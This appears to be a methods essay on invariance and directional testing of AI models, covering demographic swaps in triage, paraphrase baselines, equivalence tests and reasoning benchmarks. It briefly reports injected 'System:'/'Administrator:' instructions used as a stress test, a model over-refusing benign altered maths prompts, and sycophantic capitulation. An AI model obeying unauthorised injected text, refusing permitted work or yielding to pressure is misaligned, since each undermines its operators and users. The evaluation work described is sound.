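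One of Golsefid's families of edits also makes a debatable assumption, that a problem's original answer stays correct after conflicting instructions are added. Some of these instructions begin with words such as "System:" or "Administrator:". All four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy at some severity of this edit, including two that stayed above that level on the other five answer-preserving families. These drops are a useful warning if the added text comes from someone with no authority over the model, but following the text might be the right response if it comes from the model's operator.

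### A contested case: the patient's sex

Invariance tests of medical models often assume that a patient's sex should not affect the model's advice. Emergency triage, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, shows the difficulty with this assumption. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for those who are not urgent. The rating depends partly on the tests and treatment a patient will probably need.

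In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models to assign levels to 9,368 short case descriptions based on records from a Boston hospital. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names that matched each patient's sex and race. They then made a second version of nearly every case with the opposite sex and a new name. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms and vital signs.

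Because sex is sometimes relevant, Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from the start and left another 22 unpaired because the complaint involved, for example, pregnancy or the prostate. But sex can matter even when the complaint isn't specific to one sex, so a filter based on the complaint could leave some of these cases in the test. For example, a 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain could have an ectopic pregnancy, which is dangerous, so she may need a pregnancy test and an ultrasound that a man would not.

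Other researchers face the same ambiguity. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats a changed recommendation as a failure when the tester adds "irrelevant" demographic details, but also notes that clinicians often want to know whether a different demographic context would change the diagnosis. Each approach is reasonable for some patients. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares possible diagnoses for male and female versions of the same cases and sorts the differences using a three-tier scheme. This can help a tester separate medically justified differences from errors.

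*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) gives testers reason to doubt a language model's judgment of when sex matters. The study assigned models different genders and asked them whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. For neurology cases, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered yes 0% of the time as a woman, 33% as a man and 50% with no gender specified. GPT-4.1 answered yes 17% of the time in every condition. But for infectious diseases, with no gender specified, GPT-4.1 called gender *necessary* in 40% of cases and *relevant* in only 20%, although anything necessary must be relevant.

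### What the separate swaps found

In the main test, Young and Matthews changed sex and name together. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes after the edit, ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across the five models. They also divided the number of flips in which the model rated the woman as less urgent by the number in which it rated the man as less urgent. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference.

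A further test changed sex and name separately for the two models that most clearly rated women as less urgent. The last row of the table comes from another test, which removed name, sex and age from both versions.

| What differs | Gemini-3-Flash: flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash: ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
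| Sex only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Nothing | 0.5% | 1.22 | 11.9% | 1.00 |

The name-only swap replaces one name with another typical of the same sex and race, so its ratios do not compare a woman with a man.

In the last row, the two texts in each pair are identical, so any flips come from randomness in the model's output. DeepSeek flips almost as often there as when sex and name change, so its flip rate of 12.0% is little evidence that it uses the patient's sex. The direction of the flips is much better evidence. When sex and name changed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 68% of its flips, compared with half when nothing differed. Changing sex alone also produced a clear preference, so the word "female" or "male" seems to matter, and a matching name may strengthen its effect.

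The Gemini results are harder to interpret. Young and Matthews conclude that the bias against women appears only when both name and sex change. But they ran the separate swaps on a different server from the main test, and compared each result with the model's rating of the original case. If those original ratings came from the main test, differences between the servers could have added flips in both directions, which would raise the flip rate and pull the ratio toward 1. This would also help explain why deleting the name and sex, while keeping the age, gave a similar flip rate of 18.0%.

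Calling DeepSeek's preference an error assumes that the patient's sex is irrelevant to urgency. Concern about pregnancy cannot justify the preference, because it would make young women more urgent, and DeepSeek more often rated them as less urgent. Its ratio for patients aged 18 to 44 was 1.87. Gemini's ratio for that age group was 0.91, which might partly reflect reasonable caution, but it rose to 2.13 for patients aged 65 and over.

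Chest pain is a harder case. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in only 10. Someone might defend this difference because heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, but Young and Matthews cite evidence that emergency departments already underestimate the urgency of women's heart problems. Their test does not show which rating in a pair was correct. Emergency physicians would have to decide whether the two patients should receive the same urgency level, ideally before anyone looks at the model's answers.

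The name swap needs much less defense because a first name is not a symptom. The combined swap is only as defensible as the change of sex it includes.

### Writing down the premise

A tester can make these assumptions visible by recording them before running the model:

1. **Describe the edit.** List what changes, what stays the same and how the edit was made. Keep a count of rejected edits and the reasons for rejecting them.
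2. **Explain why it should not matter.** Name the target variable and say why the edit leaves it unchanged. Have people who know the subject answer a sample of the original and edited inputs without seeing them side by side.
3. **State the range.** Say which inputs the explanation covers, and remove the others before the test.

For a triage model, two entries might look like this:

| Edit | Why it should not matter | Range |
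|---|---|---|
| Replace the first name with another typical of the same sex and race | A first name does not affect how urgently someone needs care | Adult cases in which the name appears only as a label |
| Change "female" to "male", or the reverse, and keep the name | For these injuries, urgency and likely treatment do not depend on sex | Adults with a simple wrist or ankle injury, no other symptoms and no mention of pregnancy |

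The second entry covers far fewer patients than *EQUITRIAGE* did, but a physician might still object that a possible pregnancy affects the decision to take an X-ray. If the tester accepts the objection, they should narrow the range to exclude every affected case, including those the model passed.

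## Measuring the change against a baseline

Even when an edit is irrelevant, a language model will usually change some of its answers. The cause may be the attribute that the tester meant to change, the new wording, or chance. To tell these apart, the tester needs to know how often answers change after an edit that nobody considers important.

### Why one edit is several changes

Swapping a patient's gender also changes incidental features of the text, such as how common its words are, so Yang and colleagues compare the swap to what epidemiologists call a compound treatment. A study of "exercise", for example, might combine swimmers with weightlifters, and its result describes exercise in general only if every version has the same effect. Likewise, a gender swap measures the effect of gender only if every way of wording the swap affects the model equally.

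Epidemiologists deal with this problem in three ways. They can define the treatment so narrowly that only one version exists, try many versions and check that the results agree, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third approach. They measure how much rewording alone changes the output, and test whether the gender swap changes it more.

### Choosing the baseline edit

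A *baseline edit* is a harmless rewording of similar size to the edit being tested. To make one, Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) that the tested edit changes, then ask a language model to paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. The model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. If it never does, they normally keep the closest attempt that does not exceed it.

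For example, in a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changes one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

The size of the baseline edit matters because models change their answers more often after larger rewordings. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A baseline edit that is too small therefore makes the targeted edit look more important than it is. In one test, they added expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, to patients' messages. When asked whether the patient could manage at home, Llama-3.1-70B flipped its answers 10 percentage points more often after this edit than after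 the addition of one irrelevant sentence, but only 2 points more often than after a paraphrase matched for size.

Some testers use a simpler baseline and run the same input twice, as *EQUITRIAGE* did in one of its conditions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two models that judge which of two responses is better changed their verdicts about 14% of the time when the responses stayed the same. The median flip rate per question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on the worst questions the rates reached 46% and 56%. Because the noise varies so much between questions, a tester should measure it on the same questions used to test the edit. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated.

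Repeated runs account for randomness in the output but not for sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model against repeated runs of the original text, and 14 showed a significant effect. Only two of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

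### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The flip rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the drop doesn't count as a flip.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities directly. Let P be the model's probabilities over the possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. Then

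JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], with the sum running over the answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never share an answer. For a yes-or-no question, two shifts of the same size give quite different results:

| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | no | 0.021 |
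| 0.55 to 0.45 | yes | 0.007 |

The shift that the flip rate misses has almost three times the divergence, because it triples the probability of "no" from 0.05 to 0.15. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

JSD requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide. It also ignores direction, so a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 gets the same score as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. When a tester suspects bias against a particular group, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression. The regression codes a swap toward one gender as +1 and toward the other as −1, then estimates how far the output moves in the suspected direction.

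A model's accuracy also limits its flip rate. If the right answer is the same before and after the edit, every flip involves at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time on both versions can therefore flip on at most 10% of pairs. A less accurate model can flip more often, so comparing raw flip rates between models of different accuracy can mislead. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* corrects for this by dividing each flip rate by the highest value that the model's accuracy allows.

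### What the comparisons found

Yang and colleagues first tried their method on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They removed questions in which gender was clinically relevant, which left 919. When they swapped the patient's gender, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. It also changed its answer on 14.1% after a matched paraphrase, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase baseline, a tester could have reported that the patient's gender altered one answer in seven.

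A larger model from the same family flipped about half as often, on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. Here the difference was significant (p = 0.04), so gender seems to have some effect on the larger model, though the effect is much smaller than the raw flip rate.

These tests are *paired*. They compare the two edits of the same question, which helps because some questions are unstable under any edit. For JSD, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the gender swap for each question, then test whether the average difference is above zero. For flip rates, they repeatedly draw random samples of the questions, keeping both edits of each question together, and count how often the gender swap's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

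Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence medical experts. Yang's team applied four edits to 100 patient descriptions: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive language. With three yes-or-no questions, five measures and two models, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correcting for the number of tests. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

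A method that rarely finds anything might just be insensitive, so they also tested a change that should obviously alter the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline.

The method also detected a gender bias in how a model classified biographies of professors and nurses. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession, then swapped the gendered words. For the larger model, the swap produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase, but the regression showed that making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49. That would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38% if the two professions had been equally likely. The answers rarely flipped because the model usually gave one profession a much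 higher probability than the other.

### No larger than the baseline does not mean invariant

Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that a model ignores gender when a gender swap causes no more flips than a paraphrase. Their result means only that they could not distinguish the effect from the baseline, and a test can miss a real effect for several reasons.

The sample may be too small to detect a gender effect. The p-value for the small model on MedQA implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points for the difference between the two flip rates. The observed difference was 0.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. Gender could therefore still affect the result for three patients in every hundred. MedPerturb had only 100 cases, so it can't rule out even larger effects.

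The baseline may be too high. In medical text, small changes of wording can shift the emphasis or make a patient sound less reliable. If some paraphrases alter what a doctor should conclude, the model's output should change too, and the effect of the gender swap then has to exceed a baseline that includes these legitimate changes.

Two edits can also change a model's outputs by the same average amount even if only one shifts them in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. For Llama-3.1-70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet no demographic change had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. The significance tests used the size of each change and ignored its direction. If changing race pushed nearly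 every decision toward "yes" while paraphrasing pushed half toward "yes" and half toward "no", the two edits could have the same average JSD. Comparing the average *signed* shift after each edit would be a better test of discrimination. Yang and colleagues did not run their regression here, because each scenario had a single reference person instead of a swap in two directions.

A model that changes 14% of its answers after any small rewording is not invariant to anything. A baseline can show that changing the patient's gender has no more effect than other small rewordings, but it is still a problem for patients if their diagnosis depends on the choice between "somewhat" and "fairly".

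### What zero flips can establish

The earlier calculation for 300 city swaps works for any number of independent pairs. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Independent pairs, no flips | Highest plausible flip rate |
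|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean pairs are compatible with a model that flips on almost one input in ten. If an airline's model handles 10,000 tweets a day, even the 300-pair result is compatible with about 100 flips a day.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. A tester who writes ten paraphrases of each of 30 complaints has 300 pairs, but the ten paraphrases of a complaint share its subject, its length and how angry the customer sounds. If the model is certain about the original, it will probably be certain about all ten. Those ten results are weak evidence of how it would handle a different complaint.

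In a standard statistical approximation, n results carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of variants per item and ρ is the correlation between results for the same item. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 pairs count as about 107, and the highest plausible flip rate rises from 1% to 2.8%. With a correlation of 1, they count as only 30. A tester who has seen no flips cannot estimate the correlation from the data, so the cautious choice is to use 30, the number of complaints, as the sample size.

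### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. A small or noisy experiment is therefore likely to "pass". An *equivalence test* reverses this, so that the tester has to show that any difference is small:

1. Before running the model, state a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
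2. Estimate the difference between the edit and the baseline, with a confidence interval.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

With a 90% interval, the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most about 5%. If the tester cares only whether the edit causes *more* change than the baseline, only the upper end of the interval has to fall below the margin.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) contains a one-sided example. The study gave a language model several candidate answers to combine, and tested whether mentioning candidates made its results more sensitive to the scoring rule. Switching rules changed whether an answer counted as correct 3.2 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned candidates, with an interval from −8.6 to +2.7. The upper end was below the registered margin of 5 points, which ruled out an increase that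 large. The result would not have shown equivalence in both directions, because the lower end was below −5.

For the MedQA results, the conclusion depends on the margin. The upper end of the 90% interval, calculated from the published p-values, is about 3.0 points for the small model and 2.7 for the large one. The gender swap would therefore count as no worse than a paraphrase for both models with a margin of 5 points, but for neither with a margin of 2 points. The large model would pass at 5 points even though its gender effect was statistically significant, because a real effect can be smaller than the margin.

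The right margin depends on how much harm a flip would do. Three extra flips per hundred may be tolerable in sorting tweets but not in choosing a diagnosis. The unit also matters, because different measures can rank the same edits differently. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had language models answer a workplace survey in the role of particular employees, then changed one detail of the employee's profile. Changing gender moved the answers by 0.06 of the standard deviation among real respondents, compared with 0.49 for changing whether the person was a manager. These figures can be compared directly with differences between real people. The paper also reports paired Cohen's d, which can't be compared in this way. It divides the average change by how much the changes vary, so a small but uniform shift can look large.

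### Totals that hide individual changes

Testers often compare a model's overall accuracy before and after the edit instead of comparing its two answers to each question. This can hide the changes in individual answers that an invariance test is meant to find. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both times, it may have given identical answers, or it may have switched from right to wrong on 20 questions and from wrong to right on 20 others.

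Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found a milder version of this in current models. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the pseudo-words and another 20 with them, spread over ten different passages. This let them estimate Δᵢ, the change in the probability that the model answers question i correctly. They then calculated two scores:

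- **Instability** is the average of |Δᵢ|, so gains and losses do not cancel.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Both scores would be above zero even if the pseudo-words did nothing, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing two groups from the answers without pseudo-words and treating one as "before" and the other as "after". They then subtracted the noise from the scores.

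On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 78.0% both with and without the pseudo-words. But its instability was 4.3 percentage points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 19.7 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, but the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2.

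The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was zero on MMLU-Pro. A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model are fragile for another. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, though not in a predictable direction. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering reduced the loss in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

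Even instability misses some changes. It doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another, and if one passage of pseudo-words helps with a question while another hurts, the two effects partly cancel in Δᵢ. Instability can also be low because the model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly at baseline.

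A flip rate avoids the cancellation but mixes good changes with bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about tests in which a user disputes a model's answer, where a single flip rate counts both the times the model fixes a mistake and the times it gives in to pressure. When the right answers are available, the tester should report the two separately.

### Humanity's First Exam

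Another way to prevent gains from offsetting losses is to give credit only when the model answers every version of a prompt correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It has 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. This is not strictly an invariance test, because the right answer may differ between variants, but whether the model answers correctly should stay the same.

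Each model attempts each prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of attempts that are correct. The stricter score is the probability that the model would be right on all 16 attempts if someone drew four of the six attempts at random for each of the four prompts. For a prompt with c correct attempts, the chance that all four drawn are correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts.

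One mistake can lower a family's score sharply under this rule. Suppose a model gets three of the four prompts right on all six attempts and the fourth right on five. It is correct on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but the family scores only 33% because C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) is 5/15 for the fourth prompt.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right and scored 92.4% on the stricter score. If its mistakes had been independent across attempts, its stricter score would have been only about 70%. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few prompts that it repeatedly got wrong.

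The mistakes were much less concentrated within families. Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had just one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. The correlation between results in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20. This suggests that the models usually had the required ability but failed because of some detail in one version. A tester who tried only the original prompt would often have missed the failure.

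Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several models had failed it during development. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and the 86% figure doesn't describe easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistently a person would solve a whole family.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

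Many of these statistical issues came up in an earlier dispute about whether language models can reason. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers to make 50 variants, and tested 25 models on them. The right answers changed with the numbers, but they expected a model that understood the problems to stay equally accurate. Most models scored lower on the variants. In Apple's summary of the paper, they hypothesized that "current LLMs cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate steps from their training data.

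The ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argued that much of the evidence was weak. *GSM-Symbolic* had emphasized how widely scores varied across the 50 sets of variants. But the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% will vary by about 4 points between sets of 100 questions through chance alone. When the ICLR article tested the 25 models one at a time, only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Pooling models from different families gave some weak evidence of a general decline.

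The new problems may also have been harder. In one template, the original problem involved 62 toys, but the variants used between 100 and 500. The article estimated that the larger numbers alone would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting that problem's arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's overall decline was 5.9 points, so if other templates had the same flaw, arithmetic errors could explain much of it.

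Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that nearly all the models showed a difference in a significance test. The test compared the 50 scores on the variants with the original score as if the original score were exact. But that score came from only 100 questions, and making more variants does not reduce its uncertainty. They replied that extensive statistical testing would not add significant value to the main focus of their work.

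Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again with a method better suited to the data. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, and they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates, so 50 variants of one problem did not count as 50 separate problems. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the variants contained larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. So some of the older models did have trouble with the variants, but this was not clearly a failure of reasoning.

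*GSM-Symbolic* found its largest drop with a different edit, which added a clause that seemed relevant but was not. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and the ICLR Blogposts article confirmed that every model did significantly worse. The dispute is about whether the clauses were really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its version of the problems, so the study had a language model write new clauses, and at first it found a similar drop. It then kept only the 117 of 945 problems whose added clause another language model judged irrelevant. One rejected clause gave last month's price for an item without making clear which price applied. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

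This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a small remaining effect. The filter may also have made the test easier. A language model chose which clauses to remove, and it may have removed some that were irrelevant but likely to mislead language models. A second language model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, but the drop on its selection was still indistinguishable from zero.

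### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid the problem of harder numbers by changing the text of problems without changing the mathematics. They took problems from two years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 reversible ways. Some changes insert "not not" before words or replace terms with defined substitutes. Others reverse the order of the words, write the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleave it with a second problem. The prompt tells the model how to undo every change except "not not", which needs no explanation. The right answer stays the same because a program can recover the original problem exactly.

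Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models tested. Models with publicly available weights lost far more, up to 54% on average. They handled most word substitutions fairly well but often failed when the change broke words into separate characters. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to bypass its rules. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken these refusals for mathematical errors.

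The averages don't show the large differences between edits. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

These results are evidence against the idea that the strongest models can solve competition problems only in their familiar wording. They reveal less about how the weaker models reason, because each altered prompt requires a model to decode the text before solving the problem. A model that misreads the grid will fail even if its mathematics is sound. A useful baseline would be to ask each model to decode the same text without solving the problem, then compare accuracy only on the problems it decoded correctly.

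## Checking that the model responds when it should

A model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero after any edit. *Over-invariance* is a failure to change the output when an edit changes the right answer. Invariance tests can't detect it, because both inputs in each pair have the same right answer. In the earlier table of five candidates, the constant model failed only the tests that changed the customer's opinion.

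Each invariance test therefore needs a matching directional test that uses the same inputs and an edit of similar kind and size. If a tester pairs a one-word city swap with a complete rewrite of the tweet, a model that does not respond to any one-word edit, including the addition of "not", will pass both tests.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a well-matched pair of edits for school mathematics problems, one that paraphrases the problem and one that changes exactly one number. A model that works out the answer should keep it after the paraphrase and change it after the number edit, but a model that has memorized the answer may repeat it both times. The program that picks the number skips years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd", because changing these could turn the problem into nonsense. The study also uses only problems that the model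 solved at least once in ten attempts, because a wrong answer to the edited version would reveal little if the model could never solve the original.

### Changing a name in one question or in both

Ribeiro and colleagues included a matched pair of tests in CheckList for models that decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates, meaning they ask the same thing. In the invariance test, they changed the same name in both questions. If "Hillary Clinton" becomes "Nicole Perez" in two questions about whether Clinton will go to jail, the model's answer should stay the same. In the directional test, they changed the name in only one question. Two questions about what India thinks of Donald Trump stop being duplicates when one asks about John Green instead.

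They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers used widely in 2020. Both were about 91% accurate on the standard benchmark.

| Edit | Expected answer | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the name in both questions | Same as before | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change the name in one question | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |

A model that ignored names would pass the first test every time and fail the second. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa ignored them completely, since changing the name in both questions altered some answers. But both failed about three times as often when they should have responded to a name as when they should have ignored it. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but testers can still use the design.

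### Scoring the two tests together

A tester should start with pairs of duplicate questions and run three versions of each pair: the original, one with the name changed in both questions, and one with the name changed in only one question. The model succeeds only if it answers "duplicates" for the first two versions and "not duplicates" for the third. The table compares this joint score with the two separate pass rates.

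| Model | Invariance test | Directional test | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "duplicates" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "not duplicates" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores names but is otherwise correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Correct on every version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows why the score has to include whether the model answers the original pair correctly. A model that always answers "not duplicates" never changes its answer, and it also gives the expected answer after a one-sided name change, so averaging the two pass rates would give it a perfect score.

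A model's failure rates on two separate tests only loosely limit its joint score, the share of items on which it passes both. If it fails one test on a share *a* of items and the other on a share *b*, its joint score is between 1 − *a* − *b* and 1 − max(*a*, *b*). If Ribeiro and colleagues had run both tests on the same questions, BERT's joint score would have been between 53% and 65%, and RoBERTa's between 61% and 70%.

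When a tester has many kinds of edit, another option is to score a model by its worst result. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and computes

Δ = max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ),

where a₀ is the model's accuracy on the original and a_φ its accuracy after edits of type φ. The study labels the model's success on a problem "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. Most of the edits preserve the answer, but one adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so that the right response is to report that no solution exists. A model that is perfectly stable under rewording but always calculates an answer to the contradictory version has a Δ of 1.

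A joint score doesn't rule out every rival explanation, because a model that called two questions duplicates whenever they mentioned the same names would pass both name tests. Ribeiro and colleagues ran another test that such a model would fail. They kept a question's first word and its names, used a language model to fill in the rest, and expected the original and new questions to be labeled "not duplicates". One pair asked whether a US visa would be hard to get if Donald Trump were elected, and whether the US would accept Donald Trump. BERT failed on 30.0% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 32.8%.

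### Different images with identical outputs

Vision researchers studied over-invariance by working backwards from the output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for images that a network treats identically although people see different things in them. Let G(x) be the network's output for image x, and let o(x) be the true class according to an "oracle", such as a human judge. They call x* an *invariance-based adversarial example* if

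G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

G can be the final label, the scores for every class, or the activations in one of the network's layers. The network here is too invariant. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, it is too sensitive, so a tiny change alters its label without altering the true class.

To find such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that they could run in reverse. It converts an image into a list of numbers that preserves all its information, but uses only one number per class to determine the label. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. Each new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

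The classifier's error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was 29.5%, within the range of four other networks (24.7% to 30.4%). Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same weakness in an ordinary network, which they could not run backwards, by searching for images with nearly matching outputs.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence about the class. In their toy task, a network learned to tell with 100% accuracy whether a point lay on the smaller or larger of two spheres, but they could still move any point from the smaller sphere to the larger one without changing the network's prediction.

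The results show that a network can perform well on held-out data while disregarding most of what people use to recognize an object. Because these inputs were constructed deliberately, the results don't show how often ordinary photographs cause the same problem.

### Why training for stability can make it worse

Researchers often try to protect image classifiers by training them to keep the same label for every image within a fixed distance ε of a training image. This assumes that such a small change never alters the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that when this assumption is false, the training can make classifiers too invariant. They changed 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and these classifiers still labeled it 3.

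Their argument compares two edits of an image x. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a different digit. Other changes can be larger than ε*(x) without affecting which digit it is. For example, moving a 3 slightly to the left changes many pixels, but the result is still a 3. The person training the network must choose ε:

- If ε is no larger than ε*(x), the training doesn't cover the shifted 3, so the network may still mislabel it.
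- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the training rewards the network for calling the new digit a 3.

No choice of ε prevents both errors. A better measure of distance would help only if it placed all images of the same digit closer to x than any image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify an image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

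Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its label was correct and would not change as long as no pixel's brightness moved by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they edited images by hand within this limit, people read 88% of them as a different digit, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. An automated method changed people's reading in 37% of cases, and the network agreed with people on 60% of its images. The guarantee caused most of these errors because it forced the network to keep the old label.

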